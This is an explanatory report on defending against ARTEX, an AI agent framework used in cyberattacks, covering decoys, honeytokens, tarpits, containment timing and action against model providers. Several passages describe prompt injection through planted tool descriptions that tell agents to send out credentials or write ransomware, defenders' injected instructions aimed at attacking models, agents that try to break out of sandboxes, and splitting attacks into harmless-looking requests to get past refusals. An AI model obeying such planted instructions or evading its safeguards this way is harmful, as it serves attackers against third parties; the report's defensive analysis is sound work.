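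An alarm from a decoy is easier to trust than one from a traffic rule, because nobody has a legitimate reason to sign in to a decoy, while a burst of requests to a real portal may come from a customer's software. False alarms from decoys mostly come from inside the company, for example from its vulnerability scanner, a hired tester or an employee exploring a shared drive.

This applies mainly to decoys inside a network. MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, has tens of thousands of sensors and records nearly two billion interactions with attackers a day, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. That is at least 20,000 a day for the average sensor. If a company put one decoy on the internet and alerted its staff to every contact, they would soon stop reading the alerts. Contact with an internal decoy is much rarer and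 suggests someone has already got past the outer defences. CISA's first detailed guidance on decoys, published on 16 September, covers only internal decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a whole decoy system, such as a file server called "hr-archive" that holds nothing of value. Companies normally put honeypots among their internal servers, while researchers put theirs on the internet. An agent that finds one treats it like any other machine, listing its services, trying passwords and perhaps exploiting a weakness the defender left on purpose. The defender gets an alarm and a recording of everything the agent tried, like the one AWS made of an agent's 94 actions.

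Such recordings can reveal a technique before it does any damage. According to AWS, MadPot recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before their public disclosure. In August, an intruder tried to plant false tool descriptions for AI agents on a decoy server. The descriptions hid instructions for any agent that read them to send its credentials to an outside server or write ransomware. Computertrends reports that AWS thought the intruder was only testing the idea, since no agent loaded the descriptions and the intruder deleted the files.

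A recording can also preserve evidence that a real victim would lose. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who used a connection test in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, to start a cryptocurrency miner. They then deleted the miner's files while it kept running in memory. An investigator who reached a real server the next day would have found little evidence on the disk.

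CISA rates the complexity of honeypots as medium to high because they are complete systems with deliberate vulnerabilities. An attacker can use a poorly isolated honeypot to reach real machines. A honeypot with no old files or signs of daily use may also look too empty to be worth an attacker's time.

### The records that Amazon's decoys captured

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent MadPot sensors requests that included what AWS calls the agents' "operating memory". The sensors imitated popular services for reaching AI models, according to Cybernews.

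ARTEX's agents could give so much away because they send a request to an outside model whenever they need to decide something. Models generally keep nothing between requests, so each one has to repeat the operator's instructions, the current goal, the relevant findings and the output of the last command. Whoever runs the receiving service can read it all. @IT reports that ARTEX can also hold a pool of AI providers and access keys, and switch automatically when one reaches its limit. An operator who fills the pool with whatever the agents find on the internet could easily add a decoy, which is probably what happened here.

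According to the captured records, the agents were part of a campaign to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI services. They looked for AI applications open to the internet, extracted the keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The campaign then used the pooled keys to pay for the models that ran the agents. Amazon, quoted by The Vanguard USA, called this "a self-sustaining operation".

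The records named hundreds of targets. The agents favoured AI gateways, which relay a company's requests to several AI providers and may store a key for each, so one break-in can yield many keys. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the agents also searched GitHub, software packages, container images and notebooks.

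According to Cybernews, the operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, put companies' live sites ahead of personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. The agents also had to send all outgoing traffic through proxies and avoid government domains and targets in mainland China. A separate campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

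Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached every target in the records, and it couldn't independently verify all the outcomes the agents reported. Check Point had already seen ARTEX agents mistake a server's reply for a successful theft, so an agent's report of success needs checking. Amazon notified AWS customers who might be affected and published its findings so that others could investigate. An organization on the target list should still check its logs and replace its keys.

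The evidence about who ran the campaigns is weaker still. Amazon had "moderate confidence" that separate groups with links to China ran them. It cited Simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time-zone settings, tools used mostly by such groups, and targets that fitted Chinese interests. None of this shows that a government was in charge. Anyone can change a time zone, and an order to avoid government domains would make more sense for thieves who don't want attention than for most spies.

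Columbus Post instead applies the "moderate confidence" to the use of ARTEX. Amazon's summary says without qualification that the campaigns ran on ARTEX, so the uncertainty was probably about the operators. Columbus Post also says the activity continued to mid-November, while Cybernews says Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. Amazon's summary gives 5 November as the end of the period in which its decoys captured the requests, which doesn't establish that the attackers stopped.

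Most companies couldn't copy this method, and it carries a risk to other people. A fake AI service has to give useful answers to keep an attacker for long, and those answers may help with a real attack. *Proof Over Prediction*, by Zenity, describes an attacker who connected Strix, another AI penetration-testing agent, to one of Zenity's decoy AI services. In such cases, attackers were using other people's AI systems to attack live third parties.

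A company that uses AI services can still apply the finding by watching its bill. If a key that normally costs $40 a day costs $900, someone may have added it to a pool. A daily spending limit on each key would reduce the loss and leave the attackers with less AI to use.

### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a password, an access key or a file. CISA rates its complexity as low, and its worked example is a tripwire on a shared project drive. The following example, from an invented manufacturer, uses a fake AWS key:

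1. *Preparation.* An administrator creates an AWS user with no permissions in a spare account and issues a key for it.
2. *Placement.* The administrator adds the key to the ".env" settings file on the supplier portal's server, under the name "BACKUP_AWS_KEY". No program uses that entry, and the key appears nowhere else.
3. *Alarm rule.* The team sets its log system to phone the person on call if anyone uses the key, even if AWS refuses the request.
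4. *Theft.* At 02:14, an agent gets in through the portal's upload page, reads the settings file and copies every credential in it.
5. *Test.* Ten seconds later, the agent asks AWS which user the key belongs to. AWS answers that question for any valid key, so the key looks real. The agent then asks for a list of stored files, and AWS refuses.
6. *Response.* AWS usually delivers its log entries within about five minutes, so the phone rings at around 02:20. Because the key was in only one file, the person on call knows which server the agent broke into. The real passwords in that file need replacing too.

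The ten seconds are realistic. rud.is (2026), a security blog, describes a thief who used decoy AWS credentials ten seconds after they were issued. The thief made 19 requests to an Amazon AI model, and AWS refused them all. Five days later, a separate operator at different addresses made 34 requests in one second. In each burst, one identity check succeeded and everything else failed. A defender who blocked only the thief's address would have missed the second operator.

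CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) found similar speeds. Over five days in May, attackers using six independent set-ups took decoy keys from an AI system and tested most of them in under 90 seconds. Neither source attributes the thefts it describes to ARTEX, but the agents in Amazon's records also tested the keys they stole. Attackers usually have to use a key to find out whether it works, and using a decoy key sets off an alarm.

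An AWS key's identifier encodes the number of the account it belongs to, so a program can recognize keys from a well-known decoy supplier without trying them. A key from the company's own spare account avoids this problem.

Decoy accounts work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Deceptive Defense* describes dormant accounts that trigger an alert whenever anyone tries to sign in. If Storm-0940's password spray had included one, the first guess could have triggered the alert. An account with a guessable name will also attract stray attempts, so the alert is more useful on accounts that only someone inside the network could find. Microsoft advises warning some staff about the accounts to prevent accidental alarms.

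A honeytoken does nothing if the attacker never finds it. The ConnectWise intruders already had a working credential and did not need to search a customer's web server for keys, so the manufacturer's decoy would not have raised an alert. The alert can also come too late. In the example, the phone rings about six minutes after the break-in, by which time the five-minute Azure Key Vault theft would have been over.

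### Tarpits

CISA's guidance refers to a framework from MITRE, a US research organization, that divides the aims of deception into detecting intruders, disrupting or delaying them, and studying them. CISA's practical advice covers only detection, so defenders who want to delay or mislead an agent have less official help.

A tarpit is a service that answers very slowly, or a set of pages that leads only to more pages. The defender puts it where no customer should go, such as an unused network address or a link that visitors can't see. The agent requests a page, waits, and finds another link to follow. Each page it reads uses up some of the AI service its operator pays for. The tarpit gives the defender an early warning and more time to respond.

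ARTEX's parallel workers limit how much a tarpit can delay an attack. If a tarpit has 100 pages and takes 30 seconds to deliver each one, a single worker would need 50 minutes to fetch them all, but 20 workers would need only two and a half minutes. The operator can also set a time limit on requests with a single curl option. The extra AI costs may not matter much either if the operator is using stolen keys, because the keys' owners are billed.

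Search engines can also get stuck. A website can use a public file called robots.txt to ask them to stay away from certain pages, but attackers often read that file for hints about where to look.

A stuck agent may also become less predictable. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, told Computertrends that agents given an impossible task keep working at it and then try absurd things, such as breaking out of their isolated environments or looking for more keys. He was describing defenders' agents. If attacking agents do the same, a tarpit could lead them to probe the rest of the network harder, so the tarpit needs an alarm that someone will answer.

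### Fake wins

A fake win is planted evidence that leads an agent to conclude it has succeeded. ARTEX stops once its checks show that the agents have met their objectives. If the objective is to copy a customer table from the supplier portal, the defender could leave a database of 5,000 invented customers where an agent is likely to find it. The agent copies the fake table, the check passes, and the reporter agent reports success. The real table is still safe, and the operator may move on to another target.

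This is plausible because agents have already drawn false conclusions without being deceived, as the failed cryptocurrency campaign showed. But the defender has to guess the agent's objective. A decoy customer table won't stop an agent that is looking for administrator access. False evidence of partial success could make the attack worse, since ARTEX sends in more agents when one finds a way through.

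False evidence also has to pass the attacker's checks. In the key-theft campaign, the agents graded each credential by what it could reach, so a fake key with no permissions would probably have received a low grade, though it would still have raised an alarm when they tested it. An operator who recognizes the stolen material as fake can start again.

A thief who believes a planted customer table is real may publish it or demand money for it, and the company will then need to prove that the customers don't exist. It should therefore keep a dated copy of everything it plants, stored where an intruder can't reach it.

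### Evidence that decoys work on AI attackers

Microsoft's analysis of 25 November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), recommends all four devices. According to @IT, Microsoft said the devices had reduced attack traffic and produced highly accurate detections. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft advises using decoys to draw attacks away from real systems. Neither account gives any figures, such as how far traffic fell, how many organizations took part or how many alarms were false.

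Microsoft's experience gives its statement some weight, but the company also sells a decoy product, Sentinel Deception, which @IT names among the examples. The statement covers all the devices as a group, so it doesn't show whether tarpits and fake wins had any effect. Traffic can also fall because an operator has finished or moved on to another target.

The largest controlled comparison comes from Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a summary of their study, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers. The researchers used Honeyquest, an existing questionnaire that shows people material such as file listings and asks what they would attack or avoid. They concluded that deception still works on AI, but for entirely different reasons than on people, so defenders should deploy it differently. The study is useful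 evidence about what attracts a model, but it can't show how often a decoy would stop an intrusion, because an agent on a real network can test its guesses and revise them.

An earlier study, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), used the weaknesses of language models more directly. It proposed 15 techniques for hiding systems from AI agents, exposing the agents or trapping them. Some exploited models' limited memory or the way they split text into pieces, and others caught agents in loops. The study showed that defenders could exploit these weaknesses, but models have improved a great deal since then, so defenders should test any particular technique from 2025 on current models before using it.

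The security company Sysdig tried a related idea on real attackers. It put a file in a vulnerable system with an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the company, told Infosecurity Magazine that every AI-driven operator Sysdig tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file twice, recognized the bait and ignored it. The article doesn't say how many operators there were or how Sysdig knew they were using AI. If the repeated marker was part of the evidence, Sysdig could have mistaken an AI that ignored the instruction for a person. Morin also warned that a decoy has to suit the attacker and that distracting intruders doesn't contain them.

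### Attackers who learn to avoid decoys

Some attackers already avoid decoys. The NadMesh botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, stops attacking a suspected honeypot after ten fruitless attempts. ARTEX's developers, or anyone with a copy of its code, could add a similar rule.

The rule would weaken some defenses much more than others. An alarm that needs only one contact would sound nine attempts before NadMesh gave up. A tarpit that holds each attempt for 30 seconds would delay the attack by only five minutes, and a researcher who wanted to record a long attack would capture very little. The rule would also hurt the attacker, because a real server that refuses ten attempts in a row looks much like a dull honeypot. An agent that gives up on both loses the persistence that makes these frameworks effective against neglected systems.

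Attackers could also learn to recognize particular decoy products. If thousands of companies install the same decoy with the same default login page, attackers can program their agents to skip it with a few lines of code. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in a briefing that deception techniques must change in step with the frameworks, according to Help Net Security. It also found that many organizations can't buy and adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. A team that makes its own honeytokens can change their names and locations in an afternoon, without buying anything. CISA advises testing decoys with simulated attacks, so a team that already runs an agent framework against a copy of its own systems should include its decoys in those tests.

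All this takes staff time, which is a large part of why decoys never became standard. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, an essay from November 2026, quotes a Forrester analyst who said in 2018 that for companies "it's just something else on their network that they have to deal with". According to the essay, AI attacks probably won't change this, because they also give security teams more urgent work. But larger companies have bought several of the specialist decoy vendors, and some identity and data protection products now include decoys. A small team could start with the decoys in products it already pays for and put a few of its own honeytokens beside its most valuable credentials. Tarpits and fake wins can wait until someone publishes figures showing that they stop agents like these.

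## Containing an intrusion that moves in minutes

An alarm achieves nothing until somebody cuts the intruder off. Security teams call this containment, and it usually means disabling an account, isolating a machine or taking a service offline. It prevents the damage only if the defenders finish before the attacker does:

*detection + triage + decision + execution < the attacker's time*

Detection is the time until an alert appears, and triage is the time an analyst needs to judge whether it is real. Decision is the wait for someone with the authority to act, and execution is the time the action takes.

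### The time budget

At a hypothetical company, alerts appear 10 minutes after the event, an analyst takes 15 minutes to check one, and disabling an account takes 2 minutes. Florian Roth said that agreeing to shut down a live system can take an hour. If the decision to disable the account takes that long, the account is disabled 87 minutes after the event.

The table compares this with four reported attack times. One comes from a laboratory test by the Dutch national cybersecurity agency, in which ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and building code. The attack took 35 minutes and cost €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026).

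| Intrusion | Attacker's time | With an 87-minute response | With the decision made in advance (27 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Key Vault theft | 5 minutes | 82 minutes late | 22 minutes late |
| Fastest Storm-0940 intrusion in Google's account | 15 minutes | 72 minutes late | 12 minutes late |
| Dutch GitLab test | 35 minutes | 52 minutes late | 8 minutes to spare |
| Storm-0940's quicker routes to privileged access | Just under 3 hours | Up to 93 minutes to spare | Up to 153 minutes to spare |

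Making the decision in advance would save the company in the GitLab case but not in the two faster ones. To respond before the five-minute theft finished, the company would also need faster alerts and automated triage. If an alert took 30 seconds and software cut off access a minute later, the response would take 90 seconds.

Even 90 seconds might be too slow. Microsoft's five minutes began with the agent's search of GitHub, which the victim couldn't see. If that search took four minutes, the company had one minute between the first sign-in and the theft. The three hours also began with the initial targeting. If the attackers spent the first two hours on probing that looked like ordinary internet noise, an 87-minute response would also be too late.

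Late containment still has some value. An intruder who steals the passwords in a vault in five minutes may spend the next hour using them, and a team that replaces them after 27 minutes could prevent some of that use.

Real responses can take far longer than 87 minutes. In September, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organization that finds and reports security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites an analysis of DIVD's own assessment by the security company Symantec. Detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only after 19 hours and containment took another nine hours. Detection accounted for about 1% of the total time, so a faster alarm would have made almost no difference.

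DIVD concluded that an AI agent carried out the attack, partly because the scripts contained notes in which the agent justified its own actions, but it didn't name ARTEX. The attackers used two previously unknown flaws in DIVD's helpdesk software to take full control of the server within seconds, then copied data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that DIVD credited network segmentation and its response team with stopping them from going deeper. Segmentation has an advantage here because it works even when no one is awake to respond.

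By contrast, the intrusion at Barracuda lasted 44 hours, so an hour spent deliberating would have made little difference, but nobody knew there was a decision to make.

### How automatic containment works

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender XDR security suite, takes the first containment steps without waiting for a person. It combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, and acts when the combined signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way. A single odd event normally isn't enough to trigger it. A sign-in from a new country could be an employee on holiday, but a holiday wouldn't explain why the same account then reads password files on a server and tries to connect to 30 other machines.

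The software then chooses among several actions:

- It can disable a user's account, which stops new sign-ins.
- It can contain a user, which makes machines protected by Defender refuse that user's remote connections.
- It can contain a device, which makes protected machines refuse traffic to and from it.

A contained machine stays switched on, so investigators can still examine its memory. But it can also still reach machines that don't run Defender, so an old server without the software may remain open to the intruder.

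Each action appears in the incident record, where an analyst can reverse it by re-enabling the account or releasing the machine. Administrators can exempt accounts and devices beforehand. A factory might exempt the account that runs its production line, but an attacker who takes over that account gets the exemption too.

In a hypothetical case, an agent signs in as a warehouse manager at 02:14 and starts spreading at 02:17. A minute later, the software disables the account and contains the first server the agent used. An analyst reviews the incident at 02:40. If it was an authorized test, the analyst reverses both actions, and the manager has lost 22 minutes of access. If it was an attack, the analyst can spend the rest of the night finding out how the agent got in.

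Disabling people's accounts wouldn't have stopped the ConnectWise intruders, who signed in as an application. A customer could write its own rule to immediately disable any application that makes itself Global Administrator. If the rule disabled a legitimate application by mistake, the customer might miss one night's backup. But the program enforcing the rule would need permission to disable other applications, so an attacker who stole its credentials could use them to switch off the security tools.

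Defender's average response time covers only the attacks it caught. Because Microsoft sells the software, buyers should also ask how often it missed an attack and how often it cut off an innocent user. A company that already has Defender can have a tester run an agent framework against a few test accounts and time how long each account stays usable.

### The case against full automation

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, argues in its post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. The post appeared in September, a month before Microsoft's first report on ARTEX, so it concerns AI attacks in general.

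Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, while a defender's agent often does not. If the defender's agent blocks an address and the traffic stops, it may have blocked an intruder or a customer. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a failed attack usually just means the attacker has to try again, while a bad firewall rule can break a live business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a botched defence and one caused by an attack, except that they have no way to reprimand an attacker.

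Chismon proposes starting with the least risky tasks and judging each task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The least risky tasks often involve advising a person without touching a live system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For example, an AI could summarize reports about new threats. He also wants research into how to prove that an apparently safe action is safe. Before closing a network route, for instance, an AI might analyse traffic logs to show that the organization knows every route its clients use.

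Advice alone doesn't save enough time against the fastest attacks. Even if an AI did all the triage instantly, the invented company's response would take 72 minutes, which is too slow for three of the four cases in the table.

Chismon isn't against automation in principle. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency said in its November advice on agentic frameworks that AI defence would eventually be the best answer but would take time to mature.

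Hrvoje Englman, security chief at the IT services company Span, is similarly doubtful about letting AI isolate systems on its own. In Help Net Security's *The CISO selling confidence in a market full of breach headlines* (2026), he says the AI doesn't understand the business process, and that a server that looks unimportant may run payroll on the last Friday of the month. During real incidents, he says, senior leaders decide whether to shut down a critical service.

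MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) questions whether the speed is new. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself, without any AI, to an estimated three to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because someone activated its kill switch. The comparison is a good argument for defences, such as patching, that don't depend on a quick reaction. But WannaCry relied on one flaw in a file-sharing protocol, so closing that route kept it out, whereas an ARTEX agent that finds one route closed looks for another.

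### What an outage cost the European Commission

Chismon warns about mistaken actions, but justified ones can also disrupt services. The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October 2026 and confirmed four days later that it was a cyberattack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). The Commission temporarily took down "several applications" as a precaution and had restored most of them by 19 November.

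Two staff systems, Sysper (payslips, leave and timesheets) and MyPMO (medical reimbursements), were disrupted for more than ten days, according to Enikos' *Μεγάλη κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Both came back in the week of 16 November, but Sysper briefly crashed again on the 18th. The Commission's top crisis body held an emergency meeting about the incidents. Salaries still arrived, but some staff couldn't request leave or submit timesheets. Several officials complained that nobody had told them what was happening, and the IT department blamed the Sysper trouble on a general fault without mentioning an attack.

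If 30,000 of the Commission's roughly 32,000 staff each lost 20 minutes to the outage, the Commission would lose 10,000 hours of work. An organization can absorb that, particularly if people are still paid, but patients might come to harm if a hospital lost its prescription system for ten days.

Nobody has established how much of the outage was the Commission's choice. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* notes that Sysper and MyPMO may not be the applications the Commission chose to take down. The attackers or the repairs could have disrupted them instead. A later TechRadar article says the Commission "had to shut down two apps", which is more than the Commission said.

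The link to ARTEX is plausible but unconfirmed. The Commission's spokesperson said the attackers had used AI and a "publicly available" tool, without naming it. Politico named ARTEX. TechRadar says CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, identified the tool, but Infosecurity Magazine describes CERT-EU's 5 November warning as being about several groups around the world. The unnamed official in Politico's report said only that attackers who misuse "such tools" had targeted the Commission.

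The four days between detection and confirmation may matter more to other defenders than the name of the tool. The Commission hasn't said what its staff did in that time, and they may have taken some protective steps. But an organization that waits four days for certainty before acting gives attackers enough time to complete any of the intrusions in the table.

### Approving actions in advance

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs suggests a compromise in a set of replies to Chismon that Global Security Mag published. Organizations would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions before an attack so that software could take them without asking. Each system would need a known owner, and each action would need fixed checks and a tested way to undo it. A person would still have to approve anything with broad or uncertain effects.

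Krell also argues that attackers take a risk when they let their agents act freely, because an agent that hits the wrong target or exposes its operator could get that operator arrested. This risk probably restrains criminals more than state hackers, who are unlikely to be arrested at home for work their own government ordered.

An organization could divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | How to undo it | Who decides |
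|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's current sessions | The user has to sign in again | Nothing to undo | Software |
| Disable one employee's account | One person can't work | Re-enable it | Software, except for a short list of accounts |
| Cut off one office computer | One person can't work | Reconnect it | Software |
| Disable a supplier's application | Backups or another service stop | Re-enable it | Software for the clearest alerts, otherwise the person on call |
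| Take a customer website offline | Customers can't place orders | Restart it and check the data | A senior manager whom staff can reach at any hour |
| Delete an account or server | Data may be lost | Restore a backup, if one exists | A person, once investigators have copied the evidence |

The decisions should differ because some false alarms cost far more to act on than others. Let *c* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the loss that containment prevents if the alarm is real. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above *c* / (*c* + *L*). Suppose containment would prevent a loss of €500,000. If disabling an account by mistake costs €50 of lost work, acting is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 10,000 is real. If taking the ordering system offline costs €200,000, the probability must be above about 29%. Chismon's objection is therefore strong for the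 ordering system but weak for a single account.

These figures assume that each false alarm affects one account. An attacker who knows about the rule could imitate an intrusion from hundreds of accounts and have the company's own software lock out its staff. A cap would limit the damage, for example by letting the software disable ten accounts an hour before it needs someone's approval. The company also needs a closely monitored emergency administrator account that the software can't disable, or there may be nobody left who can reverse a mistake.

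### Teams, approvals and purchasing

According to Fastly, the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing also recommends that boards pre-approve classes of containment, because asking a person to approve every action is too slow when attackers can gain privileged access in under three hours.

According to Help Net Security, the Alliance found that the hardest problems for defenders are organizational. One is that companies built their response teams to handle one incident at a time, while the frameworks attack several sites at once. If a team needs 30 minutes per site and agents attack six sites at once, the last site waits two and a half hours before anyone starts on it. Hiring five more teams would be expensive, but software can disable an account at all six sites in the same minute.

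A second problem is approval chains that still require human sign-off. Where a person should decide, the company can name that person in advance, as Tim Burke, head of the IT services company Quest Technology Management, advised after the DIVD attack. The list of decision-makers needs a deputy for each person and a phone number that works at 3 a.m. The company can test the list by calling without warning one night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can give approval.

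The third is a purchasing process that takes longer than two to four weeks to bring in a new defence. A company that started a three-month purchase on 13 November, the day of the FBI's warning, would get its product in mid-February. ARTEX went from publication to its first malicious campaigns in about a month. Boards could set aside a small emergency budget with a shorter approval process, but rushing to buy software that can disable accounts is risky. Turning on features the company already pays for is usually quicker.

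These findings fit the DIVD timeline, in which nearly all the delay came after detection.

### Buying time and cutting off every route

Defenders can also try to slow the attacker down. Fastly says the briefing describes one responder who paused a campaign for about 18 hours by changing a website's replies to include a message to the attacker's AI model that its activity was unauthorized. That is more than 12 times the invented company's 87 minutes. But this was one campaign, and the trick presumably works only on a model that refuses unauthorized activity, while ARTEX's operators can switch to one with its safeguards removed.

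The briefing also reports a research test in which defenders sent ARTEX's traffic to an isolated copy of the target, and successful compromises fell from 50% to zero. This method lets customers keep using the real site, provided the software can tell them apart from the agents. If it can't, a customer's order may go to the copy and never be filled. Fastly sells deception technology, and its summary doesn't give the number of trials, so the result is a reason for a company to test the method itself before relying on it.

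Containment can also fail if it is incomplete. According to the briefing, some organizations that cleaned up only part of a compromise were compromised again within hours, as the agents recreated deleted accounts or came back through a second flaw. The team therefore has to disable the stolen account, remove whatever the intruder added, and close the original way in.

Teams that discover an intruder sometimes watch quietly for days so they can find every hidden way in and close them all at once. If they act too soon, the intruder learns which route they found and uses another. But an AI agent that moves in minutes could take everything while they watch. A reasonable compromise is to immediately cut off any account that can reach sensitive data or change other accounts, and to keep searching for the remaining routes, assuming the agents will be back the same day.

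## Action against the tool, its operators and its AI models

A company that shuts out ARTEX's agents does nothing to the server they run on, so the operator can send them after another company within the hour. Stopping an attack at its source would protect every target at once. The operator needs a copy of the code, an AI model to answer the agents' requests and a server to run the agents on, and other people have some control over all three.

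### Withdrawing the code

The developer, Autumn-27, was among the first to act, taking the code off GitHub on 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike reported that someone had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. Goh's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, a Reuters report, quotes a statement in which the developer blamed "the misuse of the tool" and said there would be no further public versions or support. The developer also opposed illegal use and denied any responsibility for it.

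By then the code had been public for 74 days and had more than 12,000 forks, according to Google researchers cited by Help Net Security. A fork is a copy of a project in another GitHub user's account. Many people fork a project and never run it, so the figure isn't a count of attackers, and it leaves out anyone who downloaded the code without forking it. When a developer deletes a public project, its forks stay online. GitHub could remove the forks on its own site, but not the copies on other sites or on attackers' machines.

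The withdrawal didn't stop Storm-0940, which began its password spray two days later and swept through ConnectWise customers' tenants the following week. But the withdrawal probably had smaller effects. Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, a Swedish report, cites experts who expected new users to have more trouble getting the tool. Official updates ended with the version of 24 September, so old copies may gradually stop working with newer models and tools. Other developers have continued the work, however. AntiFox, for example, was developed from ARTEX version 0.1.1, according to TechRadar.

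Authorized testers lost something too. They can no longer download the program from its original author, and a stranger's copy could contain malware.

The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that before the withdrawal, ARTEX's GitHub page included an instruction not to test real online systems. Nothing enforced this. A developer could make such a program require proof of permission before it attacks, but anyone with the source code could delete the check.

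In November, the Chinese cybersecurity company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. ThreatBook says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). A company that sells software can check who its customers are and refuse to renew the licence of anyone who misuses it, which someone who releases code for free can't do. But Google's researchers also listed an "ARTEX PRO" among the rebranded copies in circulation, so finding that name on an attacker's server wouldn't show that the attacker was ThreatBook's customer.

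### Switching between AI models

ARTEX can't plan anything without a model, which gives AI companies a possible way to stop it, but its pool of providers and keys makes that difficult. When one key uses up its quota, ARTEX switches to the next in order of priority and stops using the first for a set time, according to @IT.

Suppose an operator has keys from three AI companies, and the first company notices the attack and cancels its key. If ARTEX handles the cancellation as it handles a used-up quota, the agents continue with the second company's model almost immediately. If it doesn't, the operator can switch to that model by hand in the settings. The second company sees a new customer asking for help with a half-finished penetration test and doesn't know that the first has just banned the same person.

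The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Investigators can examine only the servers they find, so the finding is better evidence about careless operators than about Salt Typhoon.

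The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the person behind the South Korean attacks ran ARTEX on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller. The same person also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran some of its sessions on two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. A report that an attacker "used Claude Code" therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's model did all the work, or that Anthropic could see it.

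Deepwatch reports that in another campaign, which may not have involved ARTEX, suspected Chinese state hackers used a DeepSeek model for the reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. A company that sees only the commands may mistake them for routine administration, and one that sees only the plan can't tell whether anyone carried it out.

### What AI companies can block

AI companies have disrupted attackers before. Anthropic reported in August 2025, almost a year before ARTEX appeared, that a criminal had used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. After disrupting the operation, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that screens requests for similar behaviour, and shared technical indicators with partners, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks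 Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025). Anthropic warned that enforcement was getting harder because such tools adapt to defences while they run.

The disruption may have spared later victims, but it came too late for many of the 17. It also didn't keep criminals off Claude Code. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that several criminal operations had relied on the commercial version for weeks at a time. When Reuters asked Anthropic about the South Korean attacks in October, the company didn't immediately respond.

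What a ban achieves depends on how the operator gets the model.

| Source of the model | Who can cut it off | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an AI company | That company | Open another account or switch companies |
| A reseller | The reseller, or the AI company if it closes the reseller's account | Buy from another reseller |
| A stolen key | The key's owner or the AI company | Use the next stolen key |
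| An open-weight model on the operator's own server | Whoever hosts the server | Move the model elsewhere |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Account bans can't stop an attacker who runs a copy on their own machine, but running a capable model takes expensive hardware. The South Korean attacker seems to have bought access instead, and the campaign that Amazon's decoys recorded ran on stolen keys. Bans can delay operators like these and cost them some money.

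Refusals are an unreliable defense because the same request can be reasonable from one person and harmful from another. A hired tester and a thief could both write "Check this login page for default passwords." ARTEX also breaks an attack into short instructions, many of which look harmless on their own, so a company would have to look at a whole series of requests to recognize the attack. Even then, the operator could switch to a model with its safeguards removed.

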